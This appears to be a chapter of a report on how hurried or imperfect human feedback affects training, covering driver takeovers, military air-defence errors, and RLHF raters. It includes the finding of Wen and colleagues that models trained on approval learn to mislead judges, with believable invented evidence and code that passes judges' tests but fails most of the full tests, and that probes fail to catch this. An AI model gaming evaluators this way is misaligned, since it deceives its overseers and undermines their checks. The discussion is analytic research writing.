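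The first shifted point is the recorded position at three seconds minus the position at two seconds, which is 30 − 20 = 10 metres ahead and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 metres left. On the recorded path, the car has moved only 2 metres sideways when it reaches the van. On the shifted path, it has moved 3 metres sideways while the van is still 10 metres away.

Shifting can also produce bad paths. If the driver was braking, the later part of the recording may start at a much lower speed than the car's current speed. The team therefore rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the current speed by more than 5 metres per second (18 km/h), or its direction by more than 30 degrees. These limits are loose, since no car can change speed by that much in an instant. A turn that was right at one point on a road can also be wrong 20 metres earlier, and on one sharply curved ramp some shifted paths left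 the road.

For this reason the team adds the software's 32 planned paths as candidates, along with three variants of each, made by randomly stretching or shrinking the distances forwards and sideways. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, there are 134 candidates. If the driver took over unnecessarily, one of the software's own plans may be the best of them.

### Scoring the candidates

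A second model, the scorer, rates each candidate in light of the surrounding scene. In ordinary driving, and while the driver is in control after a takeover, it learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson counts for only a tenth as much. The scorer also learns that the recorded path should score lower than the alternatives. If $s_r$ is the score of the recorded path and $s_a$ is a type of average of the other scores, the scorer receives a penalty of

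$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,s_r - s_a}\right)$$

The penalty is 1.31 if the recorded path scores one point above the average and 0.31 if it scores one point below. Training reduces the total penalty, so it lowers the scores of paths that led to takeovers.

The recorded path counts as negative evidence because a driver stepped in while the car was following it. Nobody drove or judged the alternatives, so the team does not label any of them as right. The scorer has to infer which one was right from what it has learned about normal driving.

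A retraining rule that treats every takeover as a sign of a bad plan can mislead the software that scores the car's plans. If many drivers take over beside lorries when the plan is sound, that software will receive repeated evidence against passing lorries.

The team limits the damage by changing few training targets. It replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. This margin mainly rules out near-ties, because under the formula used to train the scorer, a lead of 0.1 makes one path only about 11% more likely than another to be the right choice.

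The team's test of the scorer on 15,202 moments of ordinary expert driving gave good reason not to trust it everywhere. The paths it chose were on average 1.56 metres from the expert's, while the closest available candidates averaged 0.33 metres away. In the final system, the scorer replaced about 34% of the targets in the six-second windows. The team then retrained the parts of the driving software that propose and select paths.

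### What the retrained software did

Ren and colleagues tested the software in scenes rebuilt from takeovers that they had kept out of training. They turned the recordings into moving three-dimensional scenes, so the simulator could show what the car would see if it took a different path. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, including checks for collisions with moving objects, fixed obstacles and kerbs. The number of scenes of each type can be calculated from the published percentages.

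| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed software | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Bypassing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
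| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall, so late and unnecessary takeovers did not make the raw data useless. Direct imitation did worse than the deployed software by five of 245 cut-in scenes and one of 49 bypass scenes, but chance could easily explain differences that small. The full method's advantage over direct imitation, 37 scenes out of 587, is more convincing.

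In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. With the deployed software, the car braked at no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. With the retrained software, it braked earlier, at up to about 3.8 metres per second squared, and almost stopped, which let the pedestrian pass.

In further tests, the success rate depended on both the shifted paths and the random variants of the software's plans. It was about 75% with one shifted path, 76% with three, and 81% with all five, which suggests that some corrections needed to start at least two seconds earlier. Shifting was not enough by itself, since five shifted paths with no random variants gave a success rate of 73%, slightly below direct imitation on nearly the same scenes. With five variants of each plan instead of three, the rate was 79%. If the team chose its final settings by comparing results on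 these scenes, the 81.60% figure is probably somewhat too high.

The team also tried a scorer, inspired by TakeAD, that treats the driver's recorded path as the preferred one. This scorer succeeded in 76.31% of scenes, compared with 81.39% for the full method on the same set. Assuming that the recorded path is preferred seems to work less well with real drivers than with a perfect simulated expert.

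Replacing targets without the time window and the margin also did worse than selective replacement, but by only 12 scenes out of 591. Without these limits, the scorer changed 78% of the targets before takeovers, and the success rate was 79.36%. The team removed both limits together, so the test does not show which of them helped.

The deployed software passed 71% of these scenes without a driver, although every scene came from a real takeover. This suggests that many drivers were not preventing a crash. Some of those takeovers may still have been necessary, because a car can avoid a collision and still miss its turn or frighten its passengers, and a simulated run can differ from the original drive. Developers could use such reconstructions to sort takeovers by letting the software carry on with its original plan and checking what happens.

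The other vehicles in the simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a driver behind can't react if the retrained car brakes early, and an oncoming driver can't give way. The results could therefore understate the retrained car's performance in some scenes and overstate it in others. All the scenes came from takeovers, so they do not show whether retraining made the car worse where drivers had been content to let it drive.

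Ren and colleagues showed that correcting imperfect takeovers can improve the software. They did not measure the drivers' stress, tiredness or time at the wheel, so their experiment does not show that pressure caused the imperfections. With those measurements, a developer could check whether tired drivers' corrections need larger shifts, or could give those corrections less weight in training.

### When the driver just prefers something else

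Drivers may also take over because they dislike how the car drives, even when it is driving safely. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), a study at the carmaker Porsche, used these voluntary interventions to personalise a system that controls the car's speed. The system slows for bends and, when the speed limit drops, reaches the new limit exactly at the sign. Drivers can override it with the pedals or change its set speed.

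Schwager and colleagues assumed that drivers press the pedals too late and too hard. To correct for lateness, their software stretches each pedal intervention backwards along the road. If the intervention ends at distance $d_n$, a point at distance $d$ moves to

$$d' = d - 0.5\,(d_n - d)$$

If a driver presses the accelerator from 200 to 260 metres along the route, the software stretches the intervention so that it starts at 170 metres and still ends at 260. The start can't move back by more than three seconds of driving. To correct for overreaction, the software then averages the driver's speed with the speed it had planned. If it had planned 70 km/h and the driver chose 90, it drives at about 80 on the next trip, after some smoothing. A driver who still wants to go faster can press the pedal again.

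Stretching an intervention makes it start earlier but leaves its end in place, whereas the method in Ren and colleagues' study moves the whole correction earlier and keeps its form. Stretching suits a small speed adjustment on a familiar road better than a swerve around a van.

In a driving simulator, 43 people drove the same route several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning system. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 34 of them rated the learning system higher. The share of driving time with an intervention fell from 54.7% to 23.0%. Part of that drop comes from how the researchers counted interventions. The ordinary system discarded each change of set speed after a drive, while the learning system carried it over, so it no longer counted as an intervention. Everyone also used the learning system second, when they knew the route and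 the simulator better.

The result supports learning from takeovers to suit a particular driver, but treating the same takeovers as corrections of unsafe driving would be a mistake. The ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit, but the learning system could if the driver had pressed the accelerator at the same place before. If a developer pooled such records from thousands of drivers who like to go a little faster, their shared preference would look like strong evidence that the software was too slow.

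The learning system also copied accidental inputs, which the affected drivers found difficult and irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues propose classifying each intervention by its likely cause and changing the car's speed only where the driver intervenes consistently over several trips. That would remove most accidental inputs but not habits, such as braking too late for the same bend, because the driver repeats them on every trip.

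## Air-defence crews and military decision aids

An air-defence crew may have to decide only once whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft, and nobody can replay the event with a different decision, so developers have little chance to notice a pattern of errors. The best-documented example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down near the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported a fighter diving towards them, but the ship's tapes show that the airliner was climbing.

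### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments from his superiors. Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with second-by-second recordings from Aegis, the system that tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles.

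The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner, Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft share. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, an operator announced an F-14 fighter after briefly seeing a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Aircraft send such codes automatically when a ship or ground station queries them. The tapes recorded only a civilian code from Flight 655. Investigators concluded that the operator had selected the airliner on the screen but left the query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

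Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, one of the superiors who reviewed the findings, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks. The airliner's pilot did not answer the crew's radio warnings, probably because he was busy with air traffic control and not listening on the emergency frequency.

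| Distance from the ship | Height on the tapes | Heights crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and falling; 7,800 ft |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

Most of the reports of a descent came from the tactical information coordinator, who kept the commanders informed about aircraft. He reported the correct altitude at 15 miles but soon began reporting that it was falling. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown a climb. The adviser later testified that he had relied on people he knew to be dependable.

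A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator's error was "scenario fulfillment". Once he was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously made the data fit that belief. The investigators also thought he might have confused the aircraft's height with its distance, which really was falling.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives a different explanation. The computer first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed it to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the jet. The tapes offer some support for this, as they show that one operator briefly selected track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Several crew members also recalled speeds of about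 445 or 450 knots, although Flight 655 was flying at about 385.

These explanations would affect training data differently. Scenario fulfilment could push many crews towards the same error whenever they expect an attack, and this crew had been warned to expect one that weekend. A reused track number could mislead even a calm crew. The investigators thought stress might have played a major role but could not isolate its effect.

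Later testimony introduced another error. Several crew members remembered a height of 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get it out of his mind. The tapes show that, while close to the ship, the aircraft was at that height only 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell. At least one person probably remembered a reading from after the decision as having come before it. A developer who asks operators to explain their decisions later could collect the same kind of mistake.

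### Opposite labels from one event

Suppose a developer wants to use this event to train software that identifies aircraft. The crew's report and the tapes would produce opposite examples.

| | Crew's report that day | Ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Height near launch | 7,800 ft, descending | 12,950 ft, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification codes | Military and civilian | Civilian only |
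| Label | Attacking fighter | Airliner |

The most harmful training example would pair the measurements on the tapes with the captain's decision, because it would teach the software that a climbing aircraft with a civilian code is an enemy. A developer could easily create this example by accident, since a computer can log radar readings and firing commands automatically but may not record the spoken reports that led to the decision. Even the Vincennes tapes did not show what the captain and his two senior officers had selected on their consoles.

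Polling the crew might not have corrected the label. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently or were only repeating what they had heard over the ship's internal circuits.

Some people did judge the aircraft correctly. One officer on the Vincennes saw it climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also decided it was no threat. According to Cox, the captain assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not transmit his assessment. He was in an easier position because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in the gun battle.

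Fogarty's conclusion that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received was about the captain's conduct, not the aircraft's identity. If a developer treated that conclusion as a reviewed label, software meant to identify aircraft would learn that firing at this one was correct.

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it probably hadn't determined the decision. Even with good recordings, they could not establish which piece of information had caused the decision.

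### What TADMUS tried to improve

A year before the Vincennes incident, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had made the opposite mistake by failing to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft, which hit it with two missiles. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the two incidents led the US Office of Naval Research to start the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme.

The programme first tested experienced officers in simulated coastal operations. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that existing systems did not serve these officers well. The team built a prototype to support both the rapid recognition that Klein had described in fire commanders and explanation-based reasoning, in which an officer looks for a story that accounts for the evidence. The prototype showed an aircraft's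 recent movements as a picture, so an officer could see a climb without remembering a series of numbers. It also set out the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat.

Officers using the prototype needed less communication to clarify the situation, identified more of the important contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results support the idea that some errors under pressure come from poor displays. On the Vincennes, the large shared screens could not show an aircraft's height as it changed, so crew members had to read it from their own consoles or rely on someone else's report.

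The programme also studied team training. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught naval teams to adapt to high workload, partly by passing on information before being asked, and reported in 1999 that the trained teams improved and outperformed a comparison group. But the coordinator on the Vincennes was already volunteering reports at every gap in the conversation. Passing on information early helps only if it is correct or someone checks it. Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, especially those that change the picture just before firing.

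These studies measured how well people performed, not whether their decisions would make good training data. Simulations have an advantage for that purpose because researchers decide in advance which aircraft are hostile, so they can compare every decision with a known answer.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can identify a threat and fire a missile with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified as threats, killing three airmen. The operators had learned to trust the system.

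The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world, but should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado also did not answer the Patriot's query, because its identification equipment had a fault that the crew did not know about.

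The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second incident. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, explains that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost so that they could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired. Its missile searched for the supposed target and hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit it.

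The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If such a system recognised all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be wrong. Trusting every alarm can therefore be dangerous even when the error rate is very low.

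In the war, two of 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. If a developer counted each launch as an operator's approval of the machine's classification, the log would contain 11 classifications marked correct, although two were wrong. The crew that fired on the Tornado had learned to trust the system, so their approval would add little independent evidence, and the order before the F-18 launch was not meant as approval.

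The Patriot incidents show that it is unsafe for developers to believe the sensors whenever they conflict with the operator, although the Vincennes incident might suggest that rule. In the Tornado case, the jet's real flight path met the rules for a missile, so accurate measurements could still produce the wrong classification. In the F-18 case, the missile track itself was false. Developers would need outside evidence, such as wreckage or the aircraft's own recordings, to correct the label.

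The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less optimistic, because people are poor at staying alert while supervising a mostly automatic system. He argues that with an inadequately trained crew, such a system is fully automatic in practice. If he is right, asking operators to approve more decisions could add human labels that reflect little human judgment.

### Drone decisions in 15 or 4 seconds

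Accident investigations can't separate the effect of a short deadline from those of training, equipment and danger. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) varied the deadline in an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies.

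An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In a third type, called moral scenarios, an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

The researchers expected the shorter deadline to make participants rely more on the AI, which would influence their decisions. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified scenarios, 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3% of the moral ones. The researchers found no effect of the deadline or the AI on these decisions. Participants felt less responsible on average with the AI (69.1, versus 75.2 without it) and with the shorter deadline (70.8 with 4 seconds, versus 73.3 with 15). The drop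 was somewhat larger in the moral scenarios.

Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower ratings under time pressure as evidence that pressure may lead to over-reliance. But people can feel less responsible without following the advice more often. The paper does not report how accurate the AI's advice was or how often participants followed it, so its results can't show whether they relied on it too much.

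If a participant ran out of time, the next scenario began automatically. The paper does not report how many decisions were missing at each deadline. Its statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included about 28 people and the analysis of responsibility included 34, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the people left out of the attack analysis were those who most often ran out of time, its results describe the participants who coped best.

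Another experiment that Salatino and colleagues cite provides stronger evidence of over-reliance. People accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and they detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. This finding is more relevant to developers because an undetected error can enter the training data as approved advice.

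Neither deadline put anyone in danger. Yates, Klatzky and Young point out in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress* that ethical rules keep the threat in laboratory experiments mild and that consent procedures remove much of the surprise. They say it is impossible to know whether the findings hold under much more severe stress. A small effect in the Brussels experiment would therefore not rule out a larger one in combat.

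### Public evidence on feedback to military AI

The reforms after the accidents mostly changed equipment, training and procedures. Crowe recommended a display that shows whether an aircraft is ascending or descending. Hawley reports that the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending its findings to dozens of Navy units so they could change their practices.

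These are examples of people learning from mistakes. They do not show that anyone used the crews' decisions to retrain software, and they do not rule it out for other systems.

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose that teams of human "AI operators" supervise autonomous weapons, much as handlers controlled elephants in ancient battles. They argue that developers would have to update the weapons' models regularly as combat conditions change, and warn that the training data will contain biases. Neither this proposal nor the fact that a weapon system records combat decisions is evidence that an armed force already trains its systems on operators' corrections.

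### Why combat labels are hard to correct

A developer who wanted to use combat decisions would often have to wait for the correct answer. About 25 minutes after firing, the Vincennes crew reported that they had destroyed an F-14. More than nine hours after the shootdown, the ship's official report still described a descending F-14, although the regional command already knew that Flight 655 was overdue. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Crowe's first public account, that the aircraft was diving outside its normal corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it. The defence secretary approved the corrected account on 19 August, almost seven weeks after the shootdown.

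The investigators did not have the flight recorder or the wreckage, which Iran was better placed to recover. Cox says the first public version of the investigation omitted that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Crowe had said the ship was in international waters and later admitted this was wrong. Iran still maintains that the attack was deliberate.

Mistakes against friendly forces can be discovered much faster. During the Gettysburg incident, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio within minutes, though the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a halt for almost five minutes. The aircrew could also tell investigators what had happened. A civilian pilot may have no way to reach the crew that is firing, and an enemy has little reason to help correct that crew's records. A collection of corrected combat decisions would therefore probably contain too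 many friendly-fire cases relative to mistakes against other people.

When an operator decides not to fire, no one may ever learn whether the target was a threat. The day before the Vincennes incident, another American cruiser, USS Halsey, warned two Iranian aircraft by radio, and they turned away. A developer who labelled them harmless because no attack followed would be ignoring the possibility that the warning had prevented one.

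Secrecy makes later correction even harder. The Navy released its Gettysburg investigation about a year after the incident, with many of the conclusions redacted. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. That may help commanders, but it lacks the moment-by-moment evidence needed to correct a training example. Even access to secret evidence may not be enough, since the Defense Science Board's classified report on the Patriot found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

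## Language models trained on hurried ratings and approvals

A chatbot's answer, unlike a combat decision, stays available, so someone with more time can judge it again. But much of the feedback that trains language models comes from people with reasons to hurry. Some are paid raters who compare answers. Others are users who approve an AI system's next step or accept its code suggestions many times a day while doing their own work.

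### Paid raters

Pay by the task rewards speed even when nobody sets a deadline. AFP (2025) quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. To make $5 an hour at those rates, a worker would have to finish 20 to 100 tasks, spending between 36 seconds and three minutes on each. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South averaged 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. Rushing paid tasks is one way to make up for the unpaid hours. AlgorithmWatch also describes a worker in India whose task was to compare two answers, the kind of judgment that reward models learn from.

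Google hires raters through contractors such as GlobalLogic. Fortune (2025) reported a labour complaint involving one of these raters, who had surveyed colleagues about pay and working conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union lists pay gaps, missing benefits and insecure jobs among the raters' grievances. These accounts contain little about time limits, but in 2023 OSnews quoted a Bloomberg report that Google's contract workers had as little as three minutes to check an answer, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. It is uncertain whether such deadlines still apply.

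GlobalLogic's instructions once told raters to skip a task if they lacked the expertise for it, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Android Authority reported concern about a change to that guidance. If raters can't skip these tasks, they guess where they would otherwise have left no label. Non-experts' guesses may also be biased in the same direction, because someone who can't check a drug dose, for example, has little to go on except how fluent and confident the answer sounds.

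### Judges with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on imperfect approval affects a model. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common name for training a language model with a reward model.

The team used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. In the other, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests. Each program had 34 tests on average.

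The team then hired people to judge work the models had produced before and after training. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

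| Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Judges' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Preferences from the ChatbotArena website | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

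Judges approved the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so they do not result from the trained models attempting different questions.

In the first row, the judges' accuracy on questions with two possible answers fell from 57% before training to 42% after it. If 11 such judges voted independently and every question were equally hard, the majority would have been right about 69% of the time before training and 28% after it. Adding judges would therefore have improved the weak labels available before training, but made the labels worse afterwards.

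The trained models' work was harder to check, even though the judges put in at least as much effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which led judges to read it less and rely more on a few tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

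The time limits applied to the people who measured the result, not to those whose judgments trained the models. The reward in the first row came from people who had been told to take as long as they needed. The reward in the second row came from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. Wen and colleagues note that these users may spend only a minute or so. The third reward involved no people during training. The team gave the model credit for passing two simple tests because its judges had typically written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. That reward matched the judges' decisions almost as well as the judges matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

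The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from haste. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points after training on the unhurried judgments and by 23.5 after training on ChatbotArena preferences. These figures give no sign that quicker feedback did more damage, although the two reward models also differed in other ways. A direct test would have the same people judge the same answers with and without a deadline, then train one model on each set of judgments.

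The results show that a flawed reward is enough to cause the problem. When the team trained models on the correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

The team also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the models trained on approval. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats the study as the closest earlier result to its own work on invented references. It notes that telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking, which takes a lot of effort. The models Wen and colleagues used had about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, so the percentages may not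 apply to current systems.

### When strain changes what raters prefer

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people wanted correct answers but failed to recognise them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a different problem, that raters' preferences change with their state. They argue that long periods of stressful work could alter raters' mood, attention and self-control, and that the preferences of raters who share working conditions could shift in the same direction.

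Their model extends the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference, by letting the scores depend on the rater's state. The reward model does not see the state, so it learns from the average. With only two states, calm and strained, the pooled preference for answer A over answer B is

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,\sigma(m_c) + f\,\sigma(m_s)$$

Here $f$ is the share of ratings from strained raters, $m_c$ and $m_s$ are the score margins in favour of A among calm and strained raters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward model learns a margin of $\ln\left(\bar{p}/(1-\bar{p})\right)$.

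Take a case in which calm raters favour A by a margin of 1 and strained raters favour B by the same amount. Calm raters choose A 73.1% of the time and strained raters 26.9%. If 40% of the ratings are strained, the pooled preference for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.269 \approx 0.546$$

The learned margin is about 0.19, less than a fifth of what calm raters would have produced. When more than half of the ratings come from strained raters, the reward model scores B higher. The last column of the table shows the results if strained raters guessed.

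| Share of strained ratings | Learned margin if strained raters prefer B | Learned margin if strained raters guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 60% | −0.19 | 0.37 |

Guessing is a random error, so it weakens the preference for A without reversing it.

A complete reversal of preference is an extreme case, but the next stage of training can magnify a small shift. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, that discourages the language model from departing from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, adding $\Delta r$ to one answer's learned margin multiplies its odds against the other answer by

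$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, strain affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of two answers. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which adds about 0.12 to the margin. A model that used to produce the two answers equally often would produce the favoured one 53% of the time with a penalty strength of 1, and about 77% of the time with a strength of 0.1. The effect on a real model would also depend on the other possible answers and on how long training continues.

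Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, their ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not change its size. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured that correlation among people who rate language models.

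Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that move on to advice, mainly when the user is distressed. They reason that people use their own feelings as a guide when they judge things, and that distress makes people seek reassurance. This is plausible, but the laboratory research on acute stress found no consistent direction in people's choices, and sustained strain may work differently again. Most of the public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderators, who look at violent or abusive material, and it isn't clear how many of them also compare chatbot answers.

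The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no evidence of the effect in any deployed model. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts, a quarter of them about neutral subjects, to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. It would measure features such as how early an answer acknowledges the user's feelings, and whether they increase after preference training. Even a clear increase would not show that tired or distressed raters caused it, because another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3. The pilot could at best detect a style that had passed from one model to another.

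Rating companies are better placed to test the idea, since they may know who gave each rating, when, and what that person had seen beforehand. They could use randomly assigned comparisons to check whether individual raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material. The usual check on a reward model measures its agreement with ratings held back from training. If the same strained workforce produced those ratings, a biased reward model would still score well.

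### Approving an agent's actions

Judging is a paid rater's job, but people who use AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, have to judge the agent's actions while thinking about something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a figure of 97%.

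Most requests are for routine commands that deserve approval, so that rate does not prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks provides a better measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

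This is some of the most direct evidence that repeated approval is associated with poorer judgment, but it probably overstates the problem for people working on their own projects, because the testers were in a test environment and had little to lose. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is a difference between people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

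Programmers judge their own care more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went ahead with automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so careful reading would not always have helped. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits anything the script contains.

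The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual actions. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different, and a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does. Still, a developer looking for considered feedback would probably find more of it in responses to plans.

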